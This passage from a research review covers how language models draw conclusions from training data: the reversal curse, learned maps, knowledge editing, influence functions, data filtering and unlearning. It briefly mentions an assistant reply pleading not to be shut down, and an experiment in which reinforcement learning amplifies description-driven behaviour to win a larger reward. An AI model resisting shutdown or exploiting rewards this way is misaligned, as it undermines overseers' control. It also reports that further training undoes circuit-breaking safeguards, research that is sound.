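All these models learned from a concentrated set of examples, whereas clues in pretraining data would be scattered among an enormous amount of unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make a pattern harder to find, but they note that more varied data might help. This matters for anyone who hopes to keep a model from learning a fact by deleting every statement of it, because the model might still infer the fact from scattered clues. So far, the evidence comes mainly from cases much smaller or simpler than pretraining.

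*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) compares fine-tuning with continued pretraining, using descriptions of where places lie relative to one another. The fine-tuned model predicted distances and directions better, but the model given continued pretraining had a clearer internal map, from which a small classifier could recover the places' coordinates more accurately. Good predictions are therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model has worked out the underlying geography.

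In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models could usually find the shortest route between two intersections, but the street map implied by their outputs looked little like the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a much more faithful map in a model trained on random walks through Manhattan. Researchers could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its hidden states with at least 90% accuracy. The contrast doesn't show that later models are better at learning maps, because the first study reconstructed the map from what the models wrote and the second read it from hidden states. A map in the hidden states may not always guide what a model writes.

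Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, compared pretraining and fine-tuning on the same hidden pattern. Park trained small transformers from scratch on statements about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines joining cities cross. The statements identified each city only by a number and never gave coordinates. A simple linear calculation could still recover most cities' positions from the models' hidden states, and a model trained on seven kinds of statement arranged the cities internally in a recognizable world map.

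Park then added Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. After fine-tuning on distances to these cities, the model could use them only in questions about distance. Fine-tuning on angles worked much better, and the model could then use the new cities in other kinds of question too. Adding distances to another type of fine-tuning data often made the results worse. But when Park included Atlantis in pretraining, the model placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as all the others.

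This seems to conflict with the success of GPT-3.5, which learned about City 50337 largely from distances. But GPT-3.5 is a far larger model, and its training data also included compass directions. Perhaps more important, City 50337 was a new name for a city GPT-3.5 already knew, while Atlantis was a new place. If fine-tuning works mainly by connecting names to existing representations, the model had no representation to connect to Atlantis.

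Even models with the same pretraining data can differ greatly in what they can learn afterwards. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small model on city data 278 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses were all within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%, although most models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on.

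To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate the hidden states of a good one before fine-tuning them. Their accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%. A similar experiment with Pythia, a family of small language models, raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-hop questions from 26% to 40%. The models therefore differed in how they represented what they knew, and this difference did not show in their pretraining loss or in most of their answers.

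Yang and Park also pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning them on the missing relations did not join the maps. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities stayed at 11%, within the range of models that had not generalized at all. These small models would have formed a single map if the same relations had been in the pretraining data.

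## Which conclusions a model draws, misses or gets wrong after reading a statement

Identifying City 50337 took thousands of examples, each of which revealed very little. But a training set also states many facts directly, and a statement can have consequences that the text leaves out. If the chatbot Pangolin answers in German, its reply to a question about the weather should be in German. If Daphne Barrington directed a film, the film's director is Daphne Barrington. Anyone who read these statements would draw both conclusions at once, but language models sometimes draw the first and often miss the second. They also learn conclusions that don't follow.

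### From a description to behaviour

Pangolin is one of seven chatbots that Berglund and colleagues invented for *Taken out of context*. Another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Raccoon responds to an adjective with its opposite. The training text described these chatbots but included no examples of their replies. After fine-tuning a model on this text, the researchers gave it a question and a chatbot's name, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would.

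They first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description. It replied correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model. The researchers attributed this difference to errors in the automatic grading. They then replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Showing the model examples of three other chatbots at work did not help unless the descriptions also varied.

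The 17% is an average over very different tasks, so a model that imitated one chatbot perfectly and failed at the other six would score 14%. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions in response to new prompts, so memory was not the main obstacle. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, partly because small models are worse at these tasks even when the prompt describes the task.

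In the harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents. A Llama 1 model with 13 billion weights had the best average score, 9%. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the documents.

Even a weak tendency to act on a description can matter if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the chatbot descriptions, but left Pangolin's description out of one copy's training data. They then trained both copies by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The prompt asked for a film review and did not mention German. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10. After 500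 updates, the copy trained on Pangolin's description was writing in German 88% of the time. The other copy never earned the larger reward, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model at least occasionally does.

Real training data also contains statements that contradict each other. To study this, the researchers made up two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave different descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 did. When the unsourced descriptions had agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version 92% of the time. It had learned to side with the more reliable source almost always, rather than in proportion to how often that source was right. When neither source was more reliable, it chose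 TechNews 60% of the time. This test only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

All these results come from GPT-3 and Llama 1. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests on a 2026 model, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models do.

### From behaviour back to a name

Abduction is inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it has rained or, if the day was dry, that a sprinkler was on. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can make such inferences when it knows the explanations only from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. The chatbots were Pangolin; Albatross, which answers only yes or no and is always wrong;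 and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels.

The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched the behavior of one of the chatbots, and asked what its name was and how it behaves. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it also did so 49% of the time with no earlier replies. It could not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowel words than before. GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of abduction.

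GPT-4o may have worked in two steps, first matching the German replies to the description "answers in German" and then matching that description to the name. Or training may have linked the name directly to German. Imran and colleagues suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, because a simple association could not produce that answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies that contained more and more vowel words but never named Axolotl. A copy that had read the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four stages, while the original model needed all seven. The copy also called itself Axolotl more often, but this effect peaked after the second stage and later disappeared. The faster learning is weaker evidence of abduction than it may seem, because the comparison model had read nothing about vowel words. Reading about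 the behaviour might have made it easier to learn even if the model never inferred whose behaviour it was.

### Why "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

The reversal curse is a much simpler failure. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictional celebrities, with 30 wordings of each. For some people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description came first. The researchers then asked questions in both directions:

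| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to marking, which required an exact match, and a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. This happened even though the training data also presented other celebrities in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible. Larger models, other settings and more data did not help either.

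Next-token training explains much of this. If *A* is the name and *B* the description that follows it, the loss on the training sentence is roughly

loss = −log *p*(*A*) − log *p*(*B* | *A*).

To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", the model needs a high probability of the name given the film, *p*(*A* | *B*), which does not appear in the loss. Training makes the model more likely to produce the film after the name, but doesn't reward changes that make it more likely to produce the name after the film. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation. They point out that a better learner would make both changes, because people often state the same fact in both orders.

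Changing the training objective changes the result, as this explanation predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text and can therefore use the words on both sides of a gap. GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none. Fine-tuning Llama with a modified objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

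Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, instead trained models on every passage both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models were far better at reversed questions than models trained only on forward text. Golovneva and colleagues argue that adding more ordinary text cannot solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many will appear in only one order.

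The effect also seems to occur with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4's training to protect private individuals might have made it less likely to answer, but Llama 1 models without such training had the same difficulty.

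Nobody seems to have run a test of fictional facts like the one with GPT-3 on the frontier models of 2026. Asking one of them who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is would prove little, because articles about the reversal curse have made her well known as Tom Cruise's mother and state the relationship in both directions.

### Symmetry and transitivity

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, blame the ambiguity of the word "is" rather than next-token training. The word can mean that two things are identical or that one belongs to a larger group, as in "Students are humans", which doesn't imply that humans are students.

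To avoid this ambiguity, Shaki and colleagues used mathematical relations. They added new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the embeddings of those tokens, on yes-or-no questions such as whether *a* = *b*. When they asked whether *b* = *a*, Llama was right 75% of the time and Mistral 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that small models can learn symmetry and that the reversal curse is a matter of language.

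But this test leaves out the hard part of reversal, which is producing one name from the other, as the model must do in the celebrity experiment. Here the question contains both tokens, and the model learns to predict only "yes" or "no", so training can adjust both embeddings at once. An ambiguous "is" also can't easily explain why GLM succeeded on the same task that Llama failed.

Shaki and colleagues also tested transitivity, the rule that if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*. Llama first learned only true comparisons between neighbours in a sequence, and came to treat every comparison as true. It correctly answered 97 to 99% of comparisons between items further apart, but only 1% when the researchers reversed two neighbours to make the comparison false.

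In another version of the experiment, the training data also included false comparisons. Llama then correctly judged 61% of comparisons between tokens two places apart and 90% of those between tokens eight or nine places apart. A model that worked through the sequence one link at a time should do worse at longer distances. Averaged over ten runs, the learned embeddings lay along a curve in the right order, much as Llama's embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 99 do. The model seems to have given each token a rough position on a scale, and distant positions are easier to tell apart. In the published version of their paper, Shaki and colleagues conclude that most of the reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers.

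This works for an ordering, but equality offers no such scale. On chains of equalities, Llama scored between 45 and 57%. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found similar failures when they taught a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights about the ages of fictional people. They presented the two facts behind each conclusion either in separate training examples, side by side in one example, or in the prompt:

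| Conclusion | Separate | Side by side | In the prompt | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, given both years | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100% | 50% |
| Someone's birth year, given a person born in the same year | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100% | 5% |
| Whether Y and Z share a birth year, given that both share X's | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Whether X is older than Z, given that X is older than Y and Y than Z | 52.3% | 51.5% | 86.5% | 50% |

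The model could answer more than 90% of questions about the facts it had learned, but scored close to chance on every conclusion. Even thousands of worked examples of the same kinds of inference raised its scores only slightly.

Hu and colleagues then taught the model to write out the facts before it answered. Accuracy rose to 93.5% for the first kind of conclusion but stayed close to chance for the second and third, because the model had to name a person with the same birth year and never named the right one. Its training questions had asked whether two named people shared a birth year, so it had learned to confirm a link without having to produce one name from the other. A chain of thought helps only if the model can retrieve what it needs to write down, and the reversal curse seems to have prevented that here.

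The researchers tested another simple inference, this time across languages. The model learned a person's birth year in English and the German form of the person's name, and then had to give the year in German. It was right 18% of the time. The average over nine languages was 9.6%, against 5% for guessing. The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion weights, so they may be a poor guide to what much larger models would conclude from the same facts.

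### New facts with old consequences

Updating a fact in a language model often leaves the consequences of the old fact in place. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by editing single facts in models' weights. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model's output should also reflect that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may also have to change.

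The researchers built a test from 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then say that Prince is Nicholas's brother, which tests symmetry. It should also answer correctly when a question uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson, or describes him as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Other questions check that the edit hasn't changed facts that should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is and that Tyka is his sister.

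Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of its consequences. Larger models did better. Edits to well-known people and places caused more logical errors, perhaps because a model has learned many more facts that depend on them. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked better than all three methods but still left many consequences unchanged.

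Shi's November 2026 experiments with changed citizenships show that this limit still affected some models in use that year. A different training method greatly reduced it, so the failure comes at least partly from how training stores the fact in the weights. But Shi used small open models and tested only consequences that depend on a second fact, while Cohen and colleagues also covered other kinds.

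### The same facts in the prompt

In several of these experiments, a model could draw a conclusion from a fact in its prompt but not after training on the same fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning more directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of documents either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it the same multiple-choice questions in both cases.

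On the celebrity facts from the reversal experiments, Gemini answered almost every reversed question correctly when it had the documents in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, much worse than guessing among four names. It consistently chose names it had learned to output after other people's descriptions. Fine-tuning had therefore failed to teach it the right answers and had also pushed it toward wrong ones.

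The difference probably arises because a prompt contains both names, so attention can find either one from the other. After fine-tuning, the link exists only in the weights, where training has strengthened it in one direction.

Lampinen and colleagues also used comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The prompt still had an advantage, but a smaller one, perhaps because the nonsense words made the prompt harder to use. These comparisons don't depend on an ambiguous "is", so the result is also evidence against blaming the reversal curse on that word alone.

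For a more realistic test, Lampinen and colleagues took facts about 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning on the articles produced some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts helped. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on text saying that eagles have wings, which is further evidence that eagles are birds. The reversal curse should therefore be weaker for things that a training set describes in many ways. But when the articles gave only one fact about a category, such as the larger group it belongs to, Gemini did little better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

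To improve fine-tuning, the weaker method, the researchers used the stronger one, putting documents in the prompt. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what follows from them, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Some conclusions reworded or reversed single sentences, and others connected one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the expanded data worked much better than fine-tuning on the original documents, and in many cases better than having the documents in the prompt.

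This does not make training itself better at drawing conclusions, because the model reads them as statements. It also works only for conclusions that a person or model has written down. A prompt can hold a small set of articles but not a whole pretraining corpus, so a developer would need another way to bring related documents together.

Training sometimes works better than putting the information in the prompt. In experiments by Shaki and colleagues, Llama got 37 to 39% of the longer comparisons right with the sequence in its prompt, far below its scores after training. GPT-3.5 also identified hidden cities better after fine-tuning than from a prompt. In both cases, training could gradually build a representation, such as a position on a scale or a map, that the models seem not to have built from a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and say reasoning models still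 need study. No similar comparison seems to have appeared for a model released in 2026.

### One mechanism for sound and baseless conclusions

A model that draws more conclusions from what it reads may also draw more false ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism produces both the true conclusions and the false ones. Suppose a model learns that Alice and Raul live in France. If it also learns that Alice speaks French, it may conclude that Raul does too, which is a reasonable guess. If it instead learns that Alice writes code in Java, it may conclude that Raul does too, although living in France is no reason to use Java.

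To test this, the researchers invented groups of people and gave everyone in a group the same two properties, such as a profession and a favourite colour. The training data stated both properties for 20% of the people and only the first for the rest. The models then had to supply the missing one. One set used real pairs of cities and languages. Another paired each city with the wrong language, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top of the list and guessing would average 4.5:

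| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

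The models did best with the real languages, probably because they already knew them from pretraining. But in most cases they also learned the arbitrary pairs, and as few as four people with both properties in each group were enough. Qwen was the main exception, doing no better than chance when the languages were wrong.

"Hallucination" may be too harsh a word for some of these answers. If every person in France whose programming language appears in the training data uses Java, Java is a sensible guess for Raul. The model's mistake is to treat four examples as a rule and state the guess as a fact. A model that took causes into account would need much more evidence to link countries with programming languages than with spoken languages.

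Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a very small transformer that has one attention layer and no MLP. Its value matrix selects what to take from each earlier position, and its output matrix turns that into a contribution to the prediction. Theorists often multiply the two into a single matrix to simplify their calculations. This doesn't change what the network can compute, but it changes what the network learns. Both versions memorized the training data equally well, but only the one with separate matrices learned to supply missing properties such as Raul's.

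The difference comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step. Many sets of weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends toward ones that are small in a particular sense. A simplified example shows how this affects Raul. Each number in the table is how strongly the network links a person to a property. Training requires three of the links, and *x* is free:

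| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in France | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | *x* |

With a single matrix, gradient descent favours the smallest sum of squares, which here is 3 + *x*². That is smallest when *x* = 0, so the network has no opinion about Raul and Java. With separate matrices, it favours the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for the whole table. Here the norm is

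√(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|).

This is about 2.24 when *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of exactly 2 when *x* = 1. At *x* = 1, Raul's column is the same as Alice's, so one pattern describes both people. The network links Raul to Java because that is the simpler way to fit its training data.

In the full result, the strength of this unstated link depends only on how many people have both properties in the training data compared with how many have one. If the network's preference for each correct training answer is at least 1, its preference for an unstated answer is at least

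min(√(*m*₂ ÷ *m*₁), 1),

where *m*₂ people have both properties and *m*₁ have only the first. With one person of the first kind for every four of the second, as in the experiments with language models, this is one half. It is above zero whenever *m*₂ is, which would explain why so few examples are enough. Whether one property causes the other does not enter the calculation at all.

The proof assumes that the network's attention to the person and the relation is fixed, whereas large models have many layers and extensive earlier training. It is better evidence that this mechanism is possible than that it explains the results for Llama or Gemma. But the proof is consistent with one difference between experiments. In these experiments, many people share each country, so a single pattern can serve them all, while the failed chains about fictional families had no shared pattern.

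The five language models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion weights, and no one seems to have published a repeat with a frontier model from 2026. A larger model's knowledge of the world might keep it from learning an arbitrary link, or it might learn one from even fewer examples.

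## What searching or filtering the training data can and cannot show

Even a complete list of the facts stated in a model's training data would leave out most of what follows from them. One of the invented worlds that Zhang and Chen used has 500 entities, each with 10 relations to other entities, which makes 5,000 single facts. Each fact leads to an entity with 10 relations of its own, so there are 50,000 two-step chains and 500,000 three-step chains. In general, with *N* entities and *R* relations each,

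chains of *k* steps = *N* × *R*ᵏ.

Real facts are less regular. For example, a person can have a spouse but a chemical element can't. The number of consequences still grows much faster than the number of facts.

Most of these chains are trivial. Some lead back to where they started, like the spouse of someone's spouse. Others lead to facts that almost nobody wants to know. For example, the training text of any large model probably implies the day of the month on which the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for Taylor Swift's birth year was born.

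An inspector can't identify the few chains that matter from the facts alone. Whether a conclusion is useful or dangerous depends on what someone wants to do with it, and every fact that leads to it may look harmless. The inspector could generate all the chains and judge each result, but even this tiny world has half a million three-step conclusions. That count also leaves out patterns like the location of City 50337, which follow from thousands of statements taken together.

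### What a text search can establish

A text search can show whether a sentence is in the training data, or whether two names appear in the same document. This helps to rule out shortcuts, as in SOCRATES, but a document that contains both names may not state the fact that connects them. A page can mention both Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) examined documents that contained both names from a fact. Most were broadly relevant, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

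A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the training data doesn't state a fact, because the same thing can have many names. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) had to search for ten pairs of terms to find Persian sentences that linked Albert Einstein to physics, combining two ways of writing "Einstein" with five for "physics".

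To find out whether a model learned a fact from the matching documents, researchers have to change the data and train again. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion weights, whose training data is public. They chose facts that a model had first learned during a particular stretch of training, then repeated that stretch with some documents replaced. Replacing every document that contained both names in a fact lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for documents containing both names.

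Earlier training, which the researchers left unchanged, may account for some of the remaining accuracy. It can't account for all of it, because the models did not learn the facts when the researchers removed all mentions from the stretch of training they repeated. Documents that named only one of the two must therefore have helped. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest chains of facts across documents as one possible reason, but did not test this.

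Oji and colleagues ran a similar experiment across languages. They took a model with 572 million weights that had been trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting different sentences about 500 facts. The model then had to choose the right answer in Persian from five plausible ones:

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
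| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No Persian text at all | All | 26.0% |

Deleting random sentences did no harm, so the losses came from the content of the other deleted sentences. Deleting the sentences that named both subject and object caused less than half of the loss caused by deleting every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues think the model still learned many facts from documents that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another. If so, the search missed facts that single documents contained, and the model did not have to infer them across documents. The search would mislead anyone who relied on it under either explanation.

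Some knowledge also seems to have carried over from English. After the strictest deletion, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it could answer in English, and 24.4% of those it could not. Deleting a fact in one language may therefore not be enough if the model can learn it in another.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. The direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining.

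Training on a document pushes the model's weights in a certain direction. There is also a direction that would make a particular answer more probable. If the two directions are similar, the document probably contributed to the answer. The estimate is

influence = *u* · *H*⁻¹*v*,

where *u* and *v* describe how small changes to the weights would affect the loss on the answer and on the document. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the weights can move without raising the loss much.

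Calculating *H* exactly is impossible for a large model, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) presents an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, an AI assistant replies by asking not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". The most influential passages for the largest model shared the reply's theme. One came from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. A search for words from the reply would probably have missed both.

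Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that models don't typically answer by copying a few documents. A passage's influence also fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, as one would expect from the reversal curse.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same method to compare recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two of Cohere's Command R models, which answered factual questions and solved simple mathematical problems with written steps. For the model with 7 billion weights, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. For the model with 35 billion weights, the figures were 30% and zero.

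One arithmetic problem was (7 − 4) × 7, which a model could in principle solve by recalling that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found documents in the data that contained answers to such steps but had not ranked among the 500 most influential. The influential documents more often showed a method, such as computer code that calculates the slope of a line from any two points. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope problem also tended to influence its answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. Searching the training data for "21" would therefore reveal very little about how the model solved (7 − 4) × 7.

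The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, because ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. More influential documents might lie outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. The models also wrote out their steps, so the study can't show which documents support latent reasoning.

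It is also unclear how often influence functions identify the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training small models with and without the sentences that seemed to support particular facts. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. They then looked at facts that only the model trained on the full data had learned. Even with the best method, no more than about a third of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact named both of the fact's entities. In one test on Wikipedia, 66% named only one, such as a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France.

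This might mean that models learn facts partly from such sentences, as the OLMo experiment also suggests. But many of the top-ranked sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high rank to a correction that gives too much weight to names in very short texts, so at least some of the ranking is probably noise.

Retraining a model without the indirect evidence is a better test of whether that evidence matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for sentences that help a model learn a rule of English grammar without containing an example of it. They tested 15 rules on models with 67 million weights. For each rule, they retrained without the 60,000 most influential such sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than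 when they removed similar sentences at random. For the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of direct examples. Facts may differ from grammar, but the experiment shows that influence functions can find important evidence that a search for examples would miss.

Different tracing methods can give different results for the same answer, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A more basic limit is that all these methods need a question and an answer to start from, so they can help explain a conclusion the model has drawn but can't list the conclusions nobody has asked about.

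### Removing a topic before training

A developer who can't list everything a model might infer could instead delete the documents on a dangerous topic before training. *Connecting the Dots* gives a reason to doubt that this will work, since a model might still infer a dangerous fact from evidence scattered across the remaining documents.

Filtering worked well in a large experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), described in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on harmless public questions that require related knowledge. When the models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered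 data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not suffer, and most of the effect persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing topic.

These models did not infer enough from the remaining text to answer the questions. But this is a weak test of the argument in *Connecting the Dots*, because the filter removed much more than statements of particular facts, probably including much of the scattered evidence from which a model might have inferred them. This fits the results of Nadkarni and colleagues and Oji and colleagues, who found that models could still learn much of a fact after documents or sentences with both names were deleted, but much less after every mention was deleted.

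Such broad filtering also removes harmless text. For the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues also tried running a classifier on the documents that the list had flagged, and it classified nearly half of them as acceptable. The models were also fairly weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the original multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so the researchers relied on harder versions of it. A stronger model that could write out its reasoning might infer more from the same filtered data.

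O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers on the topic. Putting the relevant abstract in the prompt immediately closed the gap, and the filtered models answered well. Filtering had kept them from learning the facts without affecting their ability to use those facts.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best at keeping precise knowledge out of a model, because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and less well at preventing general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If so, filtering should also work poorly at keeping a model from reaching a conclusion that follows from ordinary science, because the premises would appear in too many documents to remove.

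### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's hidden states when it processes text on the unwanted topic. At first, this worked about as well as filtering. But the effect quickly disappeared when they trained the model further on general Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic. Those articles can't have taught it the missing facts, so the facts must still have been in its weights.

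Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering: it also stopped the models from using abstracts in the prompt. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both trained a model on the topic and gave it the relevant abstract.

A two-hop question can sometimes reveal, without further training, that a model still holds a fact it was meant to forget. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget that Yoko Ono was John Lennon's spouse, and the model no longer names her when asked directly. A tester can then ask in which city Lennon's spouse was born, which uses the fact as the first step, or who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was, which uses it as the second. Both questions are worth trying because Feng and colleagues found that a model can rely on different copies of a fact in the two positions.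 An unlearning method might erase the copy behind the direct answer and leave another intact. Similarly, the knowledge edits that Cohen and colleagues tested changed a fact but missed most of its consequences.

The answer to such a question is not conclusive, because the model might get it right by using a shortcut or get it wrong by failing to combine facts it still knows. Testers can reduce this problem by using only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning and by letting it write out its steps.

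A fact that the developer has removed completely can still follow from others. Suppose the developer removes from a model the fact that Tyka is Prince's sister but leaves the name of each one's mother. The model can then work out that they are siblings. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove one of the mothers' names and check for other routes, such as a shared father. Each further removal takes away harmless knowledge, and finding all the routes means searching the same enormous set of chains.

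### Why weak latent reasoning offers little protection

Even Gemini 3 Pro got about two thirds of Greenblatt's three-hop questions wrong when it answered without written steps, so models might seem too bad at combining facts for most of those 500,000 three-step chains to matter.

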